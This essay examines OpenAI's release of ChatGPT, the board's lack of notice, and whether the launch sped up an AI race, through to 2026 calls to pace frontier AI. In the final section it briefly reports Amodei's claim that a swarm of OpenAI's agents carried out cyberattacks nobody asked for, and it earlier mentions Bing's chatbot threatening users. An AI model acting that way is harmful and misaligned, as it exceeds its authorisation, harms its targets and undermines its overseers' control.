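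This standard assumes that people will use the new release much as they used the old ones. Developers had mostly used the earlier models through an API, while ChatGPT was a free website that anyone could use. A model that makes errors slightly less often can still make more in total if far more people use it. The team did not expect so many users, so relying on the comparison probably seemed safer to them than it was.

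They tested the model for misuse. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did the same. This is hard to reconcile with The Atlantic's report, quoted by Willison (2023), that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realize the launch had happened. Leike may have been exaggerating, or staff may have tested a model without knowing when OpenAI would release it.

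Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in the OpenAI podcast that the company still had a real decision to make about whether to launch the night before the release. In a story Chen called famous inside the company, Sutskever put ten tough questions to the model that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Turley remembered a debate over whether two more weeks would produce a better model. He was glad they hadn't waited, because feedback from users was worth more. The coming holidays were another reason to get something out. They left out chat history, although they expected people to want it, and it was the first thing users asked for. Until roughly the day before the launch, the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5".

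### What the board knew

Helen Toner, who was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when ChatGPT was released, said in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of the release. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying. She gave this as an example of how Altman withheld information from the directors, who had fired him in November 2023, only for him to return within days.

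Toner repeated the account under oath in 2026, in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Robertson and Lopatto, she said she had found out from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported. Both women had reasons to be critical, since Toner had voted to remove Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But their accounts agree that OpenAI did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT.

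"The board" can't mean every director, however, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all sat on it in November 2022, and Sutskever was testing the model the night before the launch. The complaint is that those who ran the company did not tell the directors who were supposed to oversee them. When Musk's lawyer listed witnesses, including Toner, who had accused Altman of lying to or misleading them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. His denial was general and did not address the launch. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't settle what the directors knew about ChatGPT.

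### The first days

On 30 November, OpenAI published its post and Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter as "an early demo of what's possible". ChatGPT was free to use, and OpenAI offered up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback on the model's faults. Expectations were low; Fedus told The Verge that "it couldn't even do arithmetic".

According to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The magazine's source was one unnamed employee. Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days, a figure that is better documented but also comes from OpenAI.

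Users in Japan overloaded the servers while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Turley said in the OpenAI podcast that on the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second he thought the interest might be confined to Japan, and on the third he expected it to fade. By the fourth he believed ChatGPT would change the world. But Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, remembered Altman telling staff at the Christmas party, weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. OpenAI ran short of graphics processors and database connections, and the site was often down. Visitors then saw a short poem about the outage, which Turley thought GPT-3 had written.

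Schulman spent those days checking Twitter, where screenshots of ChatGPT filled his feed. He told Heaven that he had expected it to feel intuitive to people and gain a following, but not to reach "this level of mainstream popularity". He had also underestimated how much people would probe its politics, and thought better decisions about collecting the training data could have lessened that problem.

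## Whether ChatGPT set off an AI race

ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's competitors as much as it surprised Schulman. Within four months, Microsoft and Google had released their own chatbots, and Anthropic had begun offering its model Claude to customers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called the competition an "out-of-control race" in an open letter and asked developers for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

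In an AI race, developers build or release AI faster because they expect rivals to do the same. ChatGPT could have contributed by leading rivals to release products sooner, attracting investment, or making companies less careful. The evidence is strongest for earlier releases.

### Rivals' products

In mid-December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had to move more cautiously than a startup, because a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation. On 21 December, the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". By 20 January 2023, according to the same newspaper, Google's founders had come back to help, and the company planned to unveil more than twenty AI products that year. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Google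 would probably not have changed course so quickly without ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT prompted Microsoft to act. Microsoft announced a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. But Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president who helped build the new Bing, wrote that the project started when OpenAI showed the company its next model the previous summer. Microsoft was therefore already building the product when ChatGPT came out, though ChatGPT may have changed the timing and certainly changed how much attention Bing got.

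Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, said in Fridman's podcast episode *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* that ChatGPT "kicked off a movement in the US where everything had a chatbot". He compared it to what the company DeepSeek later did in China.

Other companies had announced or released chatbots before ChatGPT. Google had described Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and it let small groups of the public try LaMDA from August 2022. Meta released BlenderBot 3 that month. In September, DeepMind described Sparrow, which it had trained with human feedback and which could search the web, much like WebGPT. Former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA opened their own service, Character.AI, to the public at about the same time. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before ChatGPT, and withdrew its demo after three days because the model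 made up science.

Schulman knew the Google papers, and told Patel in 2024 that the examples in them mostly showed a model taking on a persona for fun. He said it was "not so functional where it could help me refactor my code". So several companies could build a chatbot by 2022, but none had shown that a general assistant would be useful enough for millions of people to want it. OpenAI's competitors learned this from ChatGPT's success, without having to test it themselves.

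### Claude's delay

Anthropic's behavior is the best evidence of what a rival would have done without ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models was smaller.

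Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner emphasized this choice in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper is about costly signals, actions that make a promise believable because they would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. A company that keeps a finished product off the market gives up revenue, so outsiders have a reason to believe it when it says it cares about safety. *Decoding Intentions* argued that by waiting, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave OpenAI credit for the system card it published with GPT-4, a long document on the model's risks, but thought the rush after ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

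As a member of OpenAI's board, Toner had unusual knowledge of the company, though the paper relied on public sources. Altman complained to her about the paper a few weeks before the board fired him.

A weakness in this argument is that a signal is only as costly as the sender believes it to be, and in 2022 nobody knew how much a chatbot was worth. OpenAI's own staff expected modest interest. Anthropic gave up a great deal by waiting, but it may not have known that at the time.

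Anthropic had Claude, a system comparable to ChatGPT, months before ChatGPT came out, which supports the view that the race was already under way. So does The Atlantic's report that rumors of such a chatbot hurried OpenAI's launch. But Anthropic did not release Claude at the time, and it said it later changed its mind because the public state of the art had moved. By that account, other companies' releases led it to release Claude, and ChatGPT was the most prominent of them.

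OpenAI answered this kind of criticism by arguing that releasing systems gradually is safer than holding them back. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people, institutions and governments time to understand what is happening and adapt, while the developer learns from real use. ChatGPT was a small step in capability, since the underlying model had been available to developers for months. But the argument takes the pace of releases as given. If each release prompts competitors to hurry, releases come faster and society has less time to adapt between them.

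### Money and computing

Investors were interested in generative AI before ChatGPT. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022. In October 2022, Stability AI and Jasper, two startups that sold generated images and text, each raised over $100 million.

Investment in generative AI grew sharply after ChatGPT's release. On 23 January 2023, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion. Two days later, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described Big Tech companies and business leaders as "losing sleep over generative A.I." According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total, although private investment in AI as a whole fell.

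The large technology companies took longer to raise their spending, as their annual reports show:

| Billions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google), capital spending | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Microsoft, capital spending (year to June) | 20.6 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Meta, capital spending | 19.2 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Nvidia, data-center sales (year to the following January) | 10.6 | 15.0 | 47.5 | 115.2 |

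Capital spending covers much besides AI, and in the year after ChatGPT's release it barely rose at Alphabet and fell at Meta. The change appeared much sooner at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. Its data-center sales went from $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next. The delay between ChatGPT's release and this increase is about how long one would expect customers to take to decide, order and receive chips. But by then they had also seen GPT-4, so ChatGPT can't have been the only cause.

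The best evidence that the race was older than ChatGPT, at least in scaling, is the growth in computing power used for training. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. GPT-4, the biggest single step of the period, had finished training three months before ChatGPT came out.

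However, sustaining a steady growth rate takes more money each year. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of training the largest models had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, the cost of training a model rises from $100 million to $1.4 billion in three years. Without a popular product, the trend might have slowed for lack of money, so ChatGPT could have had a large effect without visibly changing the growth rate.

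### Safety practice

Google is again the clearest case. According to a January 2023 New York Times report, Google said in an internal presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing AI and speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. This directly links a competitor's product to a looser standard, although the presentation shows only what Google planned, not what its reviewers later approved.

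In long conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats against some users and a declaration of love for a reporter. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The company later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. The public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI released it on 14 March, after what OpenAI described as six months of safety work.

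The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording that suggests this haste began before ChatGPT. In October 2022, when ChatGPT was not yet a product, a Microsoft executive spoke to the company's ethics and society team, which had been cut from about thirty people to seven. The executive said there was very strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers at high speed.

OpenAI's own record is mixed. It held GPT-4 back for seven months after training it, which was not reckless. The main change after ChatGPT was that any mistake would reach more people. The claim that the release weakened safety practice across the industry therefore rests mainly on evidence about Google, and on the plausible but hard-to-test idea that everyone had less time.

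### Christiano's defense of RLHF

In January 2023, while Google was preparing Bard, Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had helped invent RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to make AI safer, and some people who shared his worries about AI now thought he had made things worse by making it profitable.

Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important commercially. He said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. He also thought that holding such methods back would create an overhang, in which people underestimated what the models could do, so progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed. He argued that researchers could hardly work on harder alignment problems before they had a basic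 method working, and that more ambitious proposals such as debate use the same techniques.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled that anyone would call RLHF unimportant right after ChatGPT's success, since he saw it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of developers and had made it very easy to try, and that models had improved more since GPT-3 than most people realized. He expected that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

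Schulman's comments to Patel the next year partly support Christiano. He thought a single round of training on answers written by people would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting such data perfectly even when the data is very good. But he thought several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come pretty close. He described this as looking "a bit more like RL", but it isn't RLHF and needs no reward model. WebGPT's results also fit Christiano's view, since PPO alone had improved only modestly on imitation.

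If Christiano is right, though, his argument defends only the research, not the release. He named the chat format and the free website as decisive, and Schulman's team and OpenAI's product staff added those in 2022. Another commenter's reply, that Schulman would have built something as good without RLHF, also defends only the research. Neither argument shows that the race would have started at the same time if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

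### Could someone else have built it?

Schulman has made two remarks that make ChatGPT seem less special. In 2024, Patel asked him whether anybody could have made it using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said "not exactly", but that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made "something decently close". He also said that adding a chat interface to the instruction-following model OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT would have come decently close.

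The condition matters because GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's own model, and few organizations had anything comparable. Those that did, such as Google and Anthropic, already had chatbots too. The remark thus supports the view that one of these few organizations would have released a similar product fairly soon, perhaps within a year.

In the other remark, Schulman went further, saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a web page of highlights from the interview, credits the remark to Patel's podcast, apparently by mistake. In the same interview, Schulman talks about using GPT-5 Pro, which did not exist when he spoke to Patel in 2024. The topics also match those of a different episode from December 2025, which daily.dev describes as covering dead ends, scaling reinforcement learning and building research institutions.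 A second TeamDay page words the remark differently, so the gist is more reliable than either quotation.

Schulman's example was nanoGPT, a small program for training language models that one person wrote and that runs on one machine. TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not computing power. The argument is more convincing about how few people were needed than about how little computing. A top server of 2018, with eight of Nvidia's best chips, could manage about one petaflop/s at its peak. Running constantly at that speed, it would have needed ten years to train GPT-3. Today's knowledge of better data and smaller, longer-trained models would have reduced the computing required, but a few people in 2018 would still have needed many machines or a long time.

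It is also weaker evidence about the race than it might seem. If know-how was what everyone lacked in 2018, then whatever spread the know-how was important, and the whole industry learned from ChatGPT that a chat assistant would succeed. That somebody could have built something like ChatGPT earlier doesn't mean that somebody soon would have, and in fact nobody did for three or four years.

### Schulman on racing

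Schulman doesn't seem to have said publicly that ChatGPT started a race, but he has discussed how one would unfold. In the 2024 interview, Patel asked him what should happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, arrived within a year or so. Schulman said OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment until it was sure it could handle the system safely. Patel pointed out that other companies would soon have the same capabilities.

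Schulman admitted that "the game theory is a little tough to think through". He said everyone would need to agree on reasonable limits to deployment or further training, because otherwise each would try to stay ahead, "and that might require compromising safety". He thought such an agreement was possible because only a few organizations can afford to train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how long it would hold. Asked what the companies would be waiting for during a pause, he said he didn't have a good answer.

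He preferred to avoid that situation. He said it would be safer for developers to keep releasing slightly better systems, as long as safety improved along with capability and they could slow down if things started to look scary. If everyone locked things down instead, he said, there would be a "big buildup in potential energy". This is similar to Christiano's overhang argument and OpenAI's case for gradual release, and it faces the same objection, that a company in a race may be able to keep releasing systems but not to slow down. Schulman's answer was coordination, but in 2024 he offered no mechanism for it.

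### Calls to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its premise is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026) reported the first signatures on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

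Schulman signed, as did Jan Leike, Mark Chen and Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven people listed right after Schulman in ChatGPT's credits. In a comment beside his signature, Schulman wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and that he would like labs to start designing these voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao, who studied overoptimization with Schulman in 2022 and now works at OpenAI, described the world as "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

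By September the companies' leaders were saying similar things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wrote this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The next weekend Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal, and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman was also calling for a slowdown.

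In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing frontier AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

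Amodei also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If so, any months lost because of ChatGPT mattered little. But even if a pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself, a slower start might have delayed the models of 2026 and given researchers the extra year or two with capable systems that he now wants. He has an interest here as well, since Anthropic entered the market in 2023.

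*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The Trump administration mostly left the policing to the companies. At the end of September, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

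Schulman was less alarmed than Amodei about the speed of progress. In the discussion that Patel published on 11 September, he said capabilities were not growing explosively, because although a model can write far more code than a person, it does not make its user a hundred times more productive. He still expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in perhaps three to four years, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion.

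In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, but rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that a leading developer has the most power to pull others toward safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", a concession that applies to OpenAI in 2022 as much as to his own company now.
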